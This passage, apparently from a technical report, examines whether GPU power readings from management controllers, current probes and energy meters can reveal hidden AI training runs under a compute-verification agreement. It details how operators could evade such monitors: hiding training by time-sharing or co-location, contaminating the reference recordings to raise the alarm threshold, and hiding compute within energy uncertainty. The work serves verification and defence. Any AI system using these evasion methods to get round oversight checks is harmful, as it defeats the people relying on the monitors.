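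Averaging weakens the line before the reading is taken. The fraction of its amplitude that remains after averaging over τ seconds is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If training steps repeat once per second, a one-second average always covers one whole cycle, so every reading would be the same. Real step times vary slightly, so a small fluctuation remains in the readings. Half-second averages keep 64% of the amplitude.

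| Cadence | Step length | Apparent frequency at one reading a second | Amplitude left by one-second averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 hertz | 6 seconds | 0.17 hertz | 95% |
| 0.4 hertz | 2.5 seconds | 0.4 hertz | 76% |
| 0.9 hertz | 1.1 seconds | 0.1 hertz | 11% |
| 1 hertz | 1 second | None | 0% |
| 1.2 hertz | 0.83 seconds | 0.2 hertz | 16% |

Aliasing alone does less damage than averaging because it only moves the line to a different frequency. At one reading a second, the tracker probably misses most runs because it doesn't search below 0.3 hertz, where 60% of the cadences in Ko and Zhu's range would appear. Two readings a second are enough, even for cadences above the theoretical limit of 1 hertz, because those fold back into the range that the tracker searches. A meter that filters out fast variation before sampling would lose those lines, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

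Management controllers usually fall short of these requirements. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) reports that server power is typically read once a second or less often. The H100 server's averaged GPU reading would remove most of a one-second rhythm if the average covers a full second. The B200's instantaneous reading would still show the rhythm, but at a false frequency.

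The hardware could report power more often. A presentation by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2024) describes controllers in its supercomputers that update power figures for each server and its accelerators ten times a second, although these figures are read by programs on the host rather than by an outside client. On NVIDIA boards, ten power readings a second from each of eight GPUs would take up about a third of a 100-kilohertz SMBus, and the H100's sensor also refreshes ten times a second. Faster polling would therefore mostly require new firmware settings and a power reading that is not averaged over a full second.

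Slower training runs don't need that change. The six-second steps of the 400-billion-weight example and the reinforcement learning job with 70 seconds between updates would both be visible in either kind of one-second reading, but the tracker would have to search below its present limit of 0.3 hertz. Searching lower requires longer frames, and more of the slow changes in ordinary inference traffic would fall within the search range.

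### Combining readings from many servers

Controllers measure power close to the GPUs, which gives them one advantage over a meter on the building's supply. Operators have begun to smooth swings in power to protect generators and the grid. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that some use batteries and others run extra computations when the GPUs would otherwise be waiting. With the rack-level storage that *EasyRider* proposes, a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. This would probably remove the rhythm of the training steps from the building meter's readings but not from the GPUs' own, whereas extra computation on the GPUs flattens both.

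A verifier could also make up for the controllers' slow readings by combining readings from many of them. If 1,000 servers run the same job and each controller reads one GPU's power once a second at a different moment, the verifier gets 1,000 readings a second of nearly the same cycle. Sorted by time, these readings would trace the shape of each step. This works only with instantaneous readings, because averaging over a second smooths out the rhythm.

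The method requires accurate timestamps. At 0.9 hertz, a quarter of a cycle lasts 0.28 seconds, and two readings of the line that are misaligned by more than this begin to cancel when added. If timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s seconds, the fraction of the line that survives is

e^(−(2πfs)²/2)

When training steps repeat at 0.9 hertz, timestamp errors of 0.05 seconds leave 96% of the rhythm's amplitude, errors of 0.2 seconds leave 53%, and errors of half a second leave 2%. The whole-second timestamps in the B300 manual would leave about 11%, nearly the same as one-second averaging.

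Synchronizing the clocks is the easier part. In *DiG*, Libri, Bartolini and Benini (2018) built a monitoring system for a 45-server supercomputer and used the Precision Time Protocol to keep its clocks within a microsecond of each other. The protocol relies on special network hardware that the servers' management controllers lacked, so the team attached a small computer to each server. They also cite tests in which the ordinary Network Time Protocol, properly configured, kept clocks within a few microseconds. Accuracy of a few milliseconds would be enough to find a training step.

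The delay between measurement and timestamp, which sometimes reached five seconds on Summit, is a bigger problem. A fixed delay would be harmless because it would shift every reading equally, but a delay that varied by half a second would destroy the combined signal. The GPU or the controller would need to timestamp each measurement when it is taken, rather than when the data reaches a central collector.

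A less demanding method is to calculate a spectrum for each GPU and average them. Each spectrum shows how strong each frequency is but not when its peaks occur, so the servers' clocks don't have to agree. Each controller only has to poll at regular intervals. If thousands of GPUs all show a line at 0.1 hertz, averaging makes it stand out from the noise in the individual spectra. To find the true cadence, the verifier could have half of the controllers poll every 0.8 seconds instead. In their readings, a cadence of 0.9 hertz would appear at 0.35 hertz, and one of 1.1 hertz would appear at 0.15 hertz.

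Kimpson and colleagues simulated only a single meter for the whole facility, so it is unknown how well either method would work with real controllers. Both methods also require the verifier to have some idea which servers belong to the same job. Shared checkpoint pauses could help the verifier group them.

### The rhythm of a load and its size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a 10-megawatt load does not identify it as AI. Several hundred data centers worldwide draw that much, and so do aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

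Their claim is about whether an authority could find an undeclared facility from utilities' electricity records, while Kimpson and colleagues ask what is running inside a known facility where the verifier has installed a meter. Ut records are also too coarse to show the rhythm of training steps. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities typically compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and a 15-minute average covers about 800 steps at 0.9 hertz. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data center's load as high, continuous and flat, which is how a training run looks in such records even if its power swings by several megawatts every second.

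Many kinds of customer could draw 10 megawatts, but far fewer would have a load that falls by a third and recovers about once a second for weeks. If utilities measured power several times a second at large customers' connections, they might be able to use this rhythm to find undeclared training sites too. The grid reports behind Ko and Zhu's 1-hertz figure suggest that some of these oscillations are already visible from outside the sites. But batteries could hide them, and a site that generates its own power would not appear in a utility's records.

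## What a current probe outside the GPU can tell

Batteries can hide the rhythm of a training run's power draw from a meter on the building's supply, and most management controllers read power too slowly to follow it. A probe clamped around the cable that feeds a single GPU, as in two studies from late 2026, avoids both problems. It takes hundreds of thousands or millions of readings a second and sends them straight to the verifier's own recorder, so neither the GPU's firmware nor the operator's software can alter them.

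In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, by Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp, used the probe to separate training from other work. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the probe's readings match the work an operator has declared. Both studies used an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a Hopper GPU on a plug-in card. Amodo Design, which provides GPUs with measuring equipment for security research, hosted the hardware.

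### A coil around the power cable

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wire that closes around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, which induces a voltage in the coil. This voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, and electronics in the probe convert it into a measurement of the current. A technician can fit the coil without cutting the cable. Gargiulo and Kulp closed it around the positive wires only, because the ground wires carry the current back and including them would have canceled most of the signal.

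A steady current induces no voltage in the probe's coil, and the probe also filters out changes slower than about 34 cycles per second. A GPU that draws a constant 300 watts could therefore look the same as one that draws a constant 600, and a verifier cannot add up the readings to get the energy used. The coil also does not measure the current the card draws from its PCIe slot, which can supply up to 75 watts, an eighth of the card's 600-watt limit.

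The probe's signal still carries some of the slower rhythm of training steps. The current ripples rapidly while the GPU works, and the strength of the ripple depends on what the GPU is doing. Both studies measured this strength over each two-millisecond interval. The resulting curve, called an envelope, can rise and fall once a second even though the probe filters out a once-a-second swing in the current itself.

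The main drawback is that a verifier needs physical access to the data center to fit the probes and protect them from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably need to monitor continuously on site. Fitting the probes is harder in large clusters, because GPUs in eight-GPU servers are usually modules that draw power from the board beneath them and have no individual cable to clamp. A probe on the supply to the whole board would record the combined current of all eight GPUs, and neither study tried that.

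### Seventeen models on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised work at about 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 cover 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the GPU processes several small batches before it updates the weights. They recorded each combination of model and workload ten times, reloading the model each time. The other 250 traces cover 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying memory, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU.

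Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses two random forests and the same two steps as Rahman and Tajdari's. The forests use 30 features, none of which depends on the overall strength of the signal. Twenty-two describe how the variation is distributed over frequencies, and the other eight describe properties of the envelope, such as how often it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. To test the forests on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp fitted them without any traces from some models, then classified those models' traces.

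The forests classified 97% of the traces correctly. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The macro-F1 score was 0.955. It averages the F1 scores of the three classes, so the 170 inference traces count as much as the 510 training traces.

Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, which leaves the tensor cores almost idle. During the update, the current fluctuates less and at different frequencies. Updating the smallest of the 17 models with Adam would take about 25 milliseconds on an H200. A controller that reads power once a second would usually miss an update that short, but the probe would take about 250,000 readings in that time.

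The inference traces contain only prefill-style forward passes, with the same model and batch sizes as the training traces. This makes the test demanding, because only the task differs. But the traces don't include decode, the longer phase of most chatbot requests. Kimpson later refitted the forests on the published traces and applied them to new recordings from the same type of GPU. The refitted forests flagged all of the undisguised training, none of the decode and 2.4% of the prefill, even though the new model had only 168 million weights. On the original traces, Kimpson's version, which used 25 features and 200,000 readings a second, was only 91% accurate, so part of the 97% probably depends on how the researcher processes the signal.

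It is less clear that the optimizer update would reveal a frontier training run. In the earlier example, with 400 billion weights on 16,000 H100s, each GPU would update only 25 million weights if the developer divided the work evenly. That would take about 0.2 milliseconds, once every six seconds. Some five-second traces would therefore contain no update, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp made sure each of their training traces contained at least one. Traces from a large run would also show the GPU waiting for other GPUs. These waits might be as recognizable as the update, but they don't occur when a GPU trains alone.

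### How slow the probe can be

Almost all the signal's variation during AI work was below 20 kilohertz. Higher frequencies accounted for 1.5% of the signal's power during optimizer updates and less than 0.5% during forward passes, backward passes and inference. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore tried lower sampling rates, and accuracy hardly fell.

| Readings a second | Highest frequency captured | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
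|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 4,900 kHz | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1.2 million | 610 kHz | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 153,000 | 76 kHz | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 38 kHz | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 19 kHz | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The lowest rate did better than the one above it, so differences of two or three points may be partly due to chance. A probe with cheaper electronics would probably do nearly as well.

The probe's success is weak evidence about management controllers, because the two instruments measure different parts of the signal. A controller that takes one reading a second can properly follow only changes slower than half a hertz, which the probe filters out. The phases of a training step differed most clearly below 200 hertz. Even the slowest sampling rate in the table is 38,000 times faster than the controller's and captures frequencies up to 19 kilohertz, almost the entire range that matters,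 so the experiment never removed the part of the signal that holds the information.

### Comparing the readings with declared work

A classifier that detects training needs labeled examples of it, and an operator can run a workload that resembles none of them. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be a serious problem for verification between states, because the inspected country may use models, software or even chips that the verifier has never recorded. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, forest classifiers often missed one form of disguised training when they had not been trained on examples of it.

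The proposed signature check compares later readings with recordings of approved work. An operator hiding training would then have to make it look like one particular job, such as 8-bit inference with Llama 3 70B on 128 H100s, instead of just making it look unlike training.

Inspectors would need to review the code again whenever the operator introduced a new kind of workload. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors could protect secrets by living on site, with limited contact with their home country, until what they have learned is out of date. Inspectors would not need to see sensitive prompts, because a model should produce much the same readings whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity. A harder problem is making sure that the operator is running the code the inspectors reviewed.

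*pAElla* (Libri, Bartolini and Benini, 2020) had already used a similar method to detect malware. It read a server's power every 20 microseconds and trained a neural network to reproduce the spectrum of normal work. The network did worse on unfamiliar spectra, which revealed nearly all of 95 malware programs with almost no false alarms. Libri and colleagues ran the detector on the small computers of their DiG monitoring system, because sending every reading would overload a supercomputer's network. A GPU probe has the same problem. At 200,000 readings a second, one GPU produces about 35 gigabytes of data a day, compared with less than half a megabyte for a controller that reads power once a second.

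### Twenty-three hours of readings

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with measurements from outside the chip. Kimpson's experiment covers 62 runs on one GPU, with 23.4 hours of readings taken about 200,000 times a second. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson also recorded undisguised training, non-AI work and five ways of hiding training. Time-sharing alternates training with inference, while co-location runs them as separate programs and the GPU's driver switches between them. The other three methods change the timing of the training steps or lower the GPU's power limit.

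The detector is an isolation forest, which needs examples of only one kind of work. Each of its 500 trees splits the declared recordings again and again, by a randomly chosen feature at a random value, until most windows of readings are alone. A new window that resembles many of the declared ones takes many splits to separate from them, while an unusual one takes only a few. With the software's default settings, the score is

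score = 2^(−h / 10.2)

where h is the average number of splits. A window that takes 14 splits scores 0.39, and one that takes five scores 0.71.

Kimpson fitted the forest to 340 five-second windows of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idling. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the score exceeded by 5% of windows from separate recordings of decode and idling. The monitor calculates a new score every second and raises an alarm when three of five successive scores exceed the threshold.

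The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including training hidden in each of the five ways, although the forest was built without any examples of training. Kimpson then ran it over a separate day of recordings with 192 episodes of training hidden among inference by time-sharing. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recordings cut four short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds for episodes that set off a new alarm. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably from the previous episode.

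There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It served requests for only 28 minutes, all of it decode. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. One false alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 GPUs would add up to about 27,000 a day, so a large data center would need a stricter rule or an easy way to clear alarms.

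A conventional classifier did almost as well when Kimpson fitted it to labeled recordings from the same GPU. It also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode. The test favored the classifier, which did not have to work on an unfamiliar chip. Kimpson also fitted a forest, modeled on Gargiulo and Kulp's, to a separate set of recordings. It flagged all of the declared prefill and only 0.6% of the windows from one co-location run. The signature check's main advantage is therefore that its fit needs no training examples, rather than that it detects more.

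Permitted and hidden work had similar scores. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and windows of co-location, undisguised training and non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. Only the first window of each decode run caused the overlap. The hardest case was a co-location run in which neither program paused and the driver alone divided the GPU's time. Its lowest score was 0.658, just above the threshold. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector, and such an operator would need to lower the scores only slightly.

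Readings from the same workload also change from day to day. With a reference covering several days, the check flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows. When Kimpson used a few minutes of decode from one day and a simpler threshold rule, the check flagged 29% of decode on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to record each workload on several days. The number of recordings a real service would need is unknown, because Kimpson's operator declared a single small model, while an AI company may serve dozens of models under constantly changing traffic.

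### Incomplete and contaminated references

Suppose an operator honestly declares decode, prefill and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. Kimpson simulated this mistake in two ways.

| Work in the fit | Work that set the threshold | Hidden training episodes | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idling | Decode and idling | All 188 detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
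| Decode | Decode | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode and idling | All 188 missed | No alarms |

The second row describes what Kimpson calls a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can tell, because it raises an alarm whenever the GPU is idle. The third row describes a silent failure. The forest was trained without idle windows, so it gives them very high scores. Those windows also help to set the threshold, which rises from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scores below the new threshold and goes undetected. To the verifier, this monitor looks even better than the working one, because it raises no false alarms.

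An operator can cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the inspectors record. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5% of them, the threshold rises to the scores that training produces. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold, and the monitor then missed every window of the hardest co-location run. When 50 windows of training, about four minutes, were added to the data used to fit the forest, the forest scored full fine-tuning as declared work and the monitor missed all of it, though it still detected all of the LoRA training.

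A verifier can test for this by running known training on the GPU and checking that the monitor flags it. One such test would have exposed the silent monitor in the table, which flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of contamination, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the co-location run. To catch that case, the verifier would need test jobs that resemble the declared work about as closely as a real disguise would. So although the signature check can be fitted without examples of training, auditing it requires them.

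Kimpson compares the reference to the template in proposals for verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors measure one warhead and compare others with it. The difficult part is proving that the first warhead is genuine. Inspectors at a data center would similarly have to watch the GPU the whole time the reference was being recorded and know everything it was running.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means that the GPU did something unlike the recorded work, but not necessarily that it was training. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the conventional classifier raised no alarm. A higher score is not stronger evidence of training, because hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work all scored in the same narrow range. An alarm also does not prove that any model changed, because the check flagged every window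 of a program that ran training steps and then discarded the updates.

This is a drawback for an agreement that limits only training, because a customer who starts a weather simulation would set off the same alarm as one who starts a training run. It matters less if the agreement requires the operator to declare every workload, since any undeclared workload would then break the rules.

Nuclear safeguards have a similar basis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, according to the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022). When inspectors find an anomaly, they investigate before drawing conclusions. The technical report *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* notes that anomalies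 normally have innocent causes. Kimpson proposes treating a GPU alarm the same way, since the operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change the workload.

One weakness of the comparison is that inspectors can reweigh nuclear material that is still on site, but they cannot measure a computation again after it ends. An inspector who arrives an hour after an alarm may find the GPU back at its declared work. To resolve the alarm, the inspector would need records that the operator could not have changed, such as a protected log of which programs ran. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors review the code after an alarm, but they do not specify how much access inspectors would get or how often.

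### A signature check at one reading a second

A signature check that used a management controller's readings would need no probes, but no test of one appears to have been published. Whether it would work can only be inferred from related experiments.

The method does not require fast readings. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes isolation forests as a common way to look for anomalies in supercomputer telemetry, although the aim there is to find failing hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's results with labeled examples show that slow readings also contain information about the workload. A controller also reports the level of power and temperature, which the current probe cannot report.

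The closest experiment is probably by Benda and colleagues, who used software on the host to read an L40S's counters ten times a second during three normal and three malicious workloads. The six workloads formed separate groups when their readings were averaged over a run, but during roughly the first 30 seconds, the training workload's readings overlapped with those of inference. Benda and colleagues did not fit a detector to the normal workloads alone or measure false alarms, and six very different programs are easier to separate than training hidden inside inference. Libri and colleagues also cite an earlier malware detector that learned only from normal power readings, taken every 17 milliseconds. Its designers concluded that they needed faster sampling, although they were already sampling about 60 times faster than a typical controller does.

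At one reading a second, Kimpson's five-second window would contain five power readings instead of a million. The optimizer update would not be visible, and a five-second training episode would be hard to distinguish from a short burst of requests. The check would have to use longer windows and rely on the power level, how much it varies, and any pauses.

How well that works probably depends on how much the declared work varies. A GPU declared idle should draw well under 200 watts, so a controller could easily detect training on it. Other work would also be hard to hide behind a batch job that runs at a constant load. A chatbot service is much harder to check because its power may range from near idle at night to 650 watts at midday, and the reference has to include that whole range. In one-second averages, the training GPU from the ten-minute example looks much like a chatbot GPU in its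 busy hours, except during the checkpoint. A loose threshold would probably miss the training, while a tight one would raise an alarm whenever traffic took an unfamiliar form.

Researchers could run a fairly cheap first test by repeating Kimpson's runs on a server whose controller reports GPU power, recording the probe and the controller together, and fitting a separate isolation forest to each set of readings. They would need far more than 28 minutes of declared inference, preferably several days of real traffic. They should also include recordings of declared inference contaminated with training, because 90 seconds of training in the wrong part of a recording could raise a slow monitor's threshold, as it did for a fast one.

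## Estimating how much computation was done from energy

A verifier who has found a training run still has to work out how many operations it used, and a controller's best evidence of that is energy. If the operator is honest and the verifier knows how efficiently the GPUs work, the estimate takes one division:

operations = (total energy − idle power × time) / energy per operation

The controller can supply the total energy and usually the idle power. The energy per operation must come from another source, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

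### An honest run on H100s

The H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s). *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives this figure by multiplying the chip's 132 processing units by 4,096 operations per unit per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s, but that speed applies only when half the weights are zeros that the chip can skip.

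The share of its peak speed that a GPU reaches during training is its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites an MFU of 38–43% for the training of Llama 3.1 on H100s. At 40% and the H100's limit of 700 watts,

energy per operation = 700 / (0.40 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules

or 1.8 picojoules (pJ). A run of 10²⁶ operations would then use about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules at the GPUs, which is 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Meters at the servers' power outlets would show more, perhaps 70 GWh, going by the 7.92 kilowatts that Latif and colleagues measured for a busy eight-GPU server.

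The 1.8 pJ includes the energy that the GPU would have used while idle. Subtracting the 72.5 watts that Vercellino and colleagues measured for an idle H100 reduces it to 1.6 pJ. The verifier can divide the total energy by 1.8 pJ or the energy above idle by 1.6 pJ. Dividing the energy above idle by 1.8 pJ would underestimate the computation by 10%. The second method is safer when GPUs stand unused for part of the period, because it excludes the energy they use while performing no operations.

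### When the achieved speed is unknown

MFU cannot be determined from a power reading, and 40% is a good result that many runs never reach. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found a mean MFU of 25.1% across 608 production training jobs on H100s. When they grouped the jobs by number of GPUs, the group means ranged from about 12% to 35%, excluding one group with figures inflated by a counting error. The table shows how the estimate changes with these values if every GPU draws 700 watts.

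| Share of peak speed reached | Energy per operation | Energy for 10²⁶ operations | Operations in 49 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 1.6 pJ | 46 GWh | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 1.8 pJ | 49 GWh | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% | 2.0 pJ | 56 GWh | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 25% | 2.8 pJ | 78 GWh | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 12% | 5.7 pJ | 159 GWh | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

The real spread is probably narrower, because a GPU that is often waiting draws less than 700 watts. But power falls much less than speed does. For *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained small language models on six types of GPU. With 128 texts per batch, the A100 averaged 28.1% of its peak speed and drew 307 watts. With one text per batch, it averaged 0.4% and still drew 189 watts, so each useful operation used roughly 40 times as much energy.

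The estimate also depends on the number format, because an H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8) as in 16-bit. A run that reached 40% of the FP8 peak at 700 watts per GPU would do 2 × 10²⁶ operations with the same 49 GWh.

Energy is more useful for ruling out a large run than for measuring one. When Pedersen and colleagues ran only large 16-bit matrix multiplications on an H100, power and temperature management held its clock to an average of 1,352 megahertz, 74% of the tensor cores' maximum. If the GPU drew 700 watts, each operation used at least 0.96 pJ, and 10²⁶ of them would take about 27 GWh. A cluster of H100s that used 10 GWh in a year almost certainly did not complete a 16-bit run that large, though an operator could lower the energy per operation somewhat by reducing the clock speed and voltage.

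### Why utilization does not settle the estimate

The utilization counter cannot supply the missing speed, because it measures how much of the time the GPU is busy. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, utilization on the NVIDIA GPUs was already 40–55% with one text per batch. As batches grew, it leveled off at about 90% while the MFU kept rising. On an AMD MI210, it was 100% at every batch size.

Utilization tracked power fairly closely on most of the NVIDIA GPUs. On the A100, it explained 87% of the variation in power, while MFU explained 74%. Because utilization mostly duplicates the power reading, it adds little information about how much arithmetic the GPU did.

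A verifier could instead estimate a GPU's computing speed from its power draw. Enskat and Wiesner found that power rose roughly in a straight line with MFU on all six GPUs they tested, by about 4.5 watts per percentage point on the A100. A single line for the A100 predicted power with an average error of 11%. On a reading of 307 watts, that error is 34 watts, or 7.5 percentage points of MFU. The GPU's actual MFU was 28.1%, so the estimate would be off by more than a quarter. Fitting a separate line for every combination of GPU, number format and batch size cut the average error to about 1%. A management controller doesn't report the format or batch size, though an honest operator could disclose them. Enskat and Wiesner also tested each GPU alone, so their lines don't account for the time that GPUs in a large run spend waiting for each other.

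Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, show why a single figure for power or energy cannot describe every workload. They list the cost of each kind of activity on an A100, based on published measurements:

| Activity on an A100 | Energy | What one joule pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operation in a matrix multiplication | 0.70 pJ | 1.4 trillion operations |
| The same operation on zeros added as padding | 0.37 pJ | 2.7 trillion operations |
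| 16-bit operation outside the tensor cores | 12.97 pJ | 77 billion operations |
| Moving a byte to or from the GPU's main memory | 104.88 pJ | 9.5 gigabytes |

In Karfakis and colleagues' A100 runs, energy per GPU differed by up to 6.6 times between runs that took nearly the same time. When they knew the model, the batch size and how the work was divided among GPUs, they could predict a training run's energy by adding up the energy of its activities, with an average error of 3–4%. A verifier has to work backward from one energy total to several unknown quantities, and many different combinations of those quantities produce the same total.

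A count of tensor-core activity would be much better evidence than energy. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active by the ratio of the clock speed to its maximum. In their production jobs on 768 or more GPUs, the result differed from the reported MFU by an average of 2–12% of the reported figure, depending on job size. The method requires no knowledge of the model, but converting the result into operations requires knowing the number format, because tensor cores do twice as many operations per cycle in FP8 as in 16-bit formats. The method also works only if the GPU's reports of its own activity are true.

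### Two limits on hidden work

An operator who wants to hide a training run will not give the verifier an honest figure for energy per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work such an operator could hide. It assumes that the verifier has a trustworthy power meter and knows that some declared amount of work really ran. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed and the state of the idle GPU. The result is the hidden-compute bound, β, which is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the energy reading cannot rule out, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format.

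They describe a GPU's power as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power that does not depend on computation, such as leakage current and cooling. The energy per operation depends on how many transistors switch and on the square of the voltage. It doesn't depend directly on the clock speed, because a faster clock means more switching per second but also more operations. A higher clock speed does usually require a higher voltage, and so raises r indirectly.

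A verifier who measures only P cannot determine r and F separately. A GPU that draws 200 watts above P₀ could be doing 100 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each or 200 trillion at 1 pJ. Measuring more often does not help if r and P₀ can change freely from moment to moment, so Kimpson and colleagues use only the total energy over the period. A management controller's rate of one reading a second therefore does not hinder this estimate the way it hindered detecting the rhythm of training steps.

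Their energy limit starts from the most that honest work could have used. The verifier cannot raise an alarm until the total exceeds the declared operations at their highest plausible cost, plus the highest plausible P₀. The operator can therefore run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep P₀ as low as possible, and spend the difference on hidden operations. As a fraction of the machine's capacity, the hidden work can be at most

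energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_max)

- h is the declared work as a fraction of what the machine could do in the period.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation.
- r_hidden is the lowest possible energy cost of a hidden operation.
- ΔP₀ is the verifier's uncertainty about P₀, in watts.
- F_max is the machine's peak speed in the declared format.

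More declared work gives the operator more cover, because the verifier's uncertainty applies to every declared operation. But the hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here γ is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared format. β is the smaller of the two limits. When h is low, the operator runs out of spare energy first, and when h is high, it runs out of time. At h = 1, the declared work uses the machine's full capacity and nothing can be hidden. Since the operator chooses h, Kimpson and colleagues report β for the value of h that helps the operator most.

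The requirement that the declared work really ran is strong, and a power meter cannot check it. Even an honest declaration can be badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 288-GPU job whose software overstated its operations by a factor of about three and reported an MFU of 54%, when the correct figure was 18%. If each GPU drew 700 watts, the false figure would imply 1.3 pJ per operation, which is low but not impossible, so an energy check might have missed the error. A dishonest operator could overstate the declared work in the same way to hide other work.

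### Measuring the limits on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an NVIDIA A100. In one experiment, the GPU multiplied matrices using 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. They knew the number of operations in advance, so they divided the measured energy by that number to get the energy per operation.

| What varied | Most expensive divided by cheapest |
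|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Whether the data stayed in the chip's cache or came from main memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage, which changes with clock speed | About 1.5 (an estimate) |

The number format matters most because wider numbers need larger circuits. The data values matter because a transistor uses energy when it switches, and multiplying zeros by zeros switches very few transistors. Random numbers were among the data that used the most energy, about as much as a pattern designed to flip as many bits as possible. The memory arrangement made little difference because multiplying large matrices takes many operations per byte. It would probably matter more for work such as decode, which takes fewer. The researchers did not have permission to set the clock speed, so they took the voltage factor from general knowledge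 of chips instead of measuring it.

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the actual 24.8-fold difference between the operation that uses the least energy (0.786 pJ) and the one that uses the most (19.5 pJ). If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16), most of that spread disappears, because fp16 operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.

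The GPU's idle power ranged from 62.9 watts before any program had loaded to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. To allow for meter error, Kimpson and colleagues lowered the minimum by 5% and raised the maximum by 5%, which gave a ΔP₀ of 41.2 watts.

To measure the energy used by a hidden operation, the researchers filled a series of ten-second periods with a fixed amount of fp16 work, a varying amount of extra work, and idle time. The slope of energy against extra operations is the energy needed to add one more operation to a GPU that is already on. For 8-bit integer (int8) multiplication of zeros, this was 0.53 pJ, and the researchers used 0.51 pJ to allow for statistical error. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given a figure 0.26 pJ higher, because it would include energy that the GPU would have used anyway.

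The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8, so γ is 2. With these values, the two limits meet at h = 0.42. In each second at that point:

- The GPU does 131 trillion declared operations. The verifier's uncertainty about their cost, 1.09 pJ each, leaves room for 143 joules.
- Uncertainty about P₀ adds 41 joules, for a total of 184.
- At 0.51 pJ each, 184 joules pays for about 361 trillion hidden operations.
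- The remaining 58% of the second is long enough for about 362 trillion int8 operations, so the hidden work just fits.

Dividing 361 by 312 gives β = 1.16.

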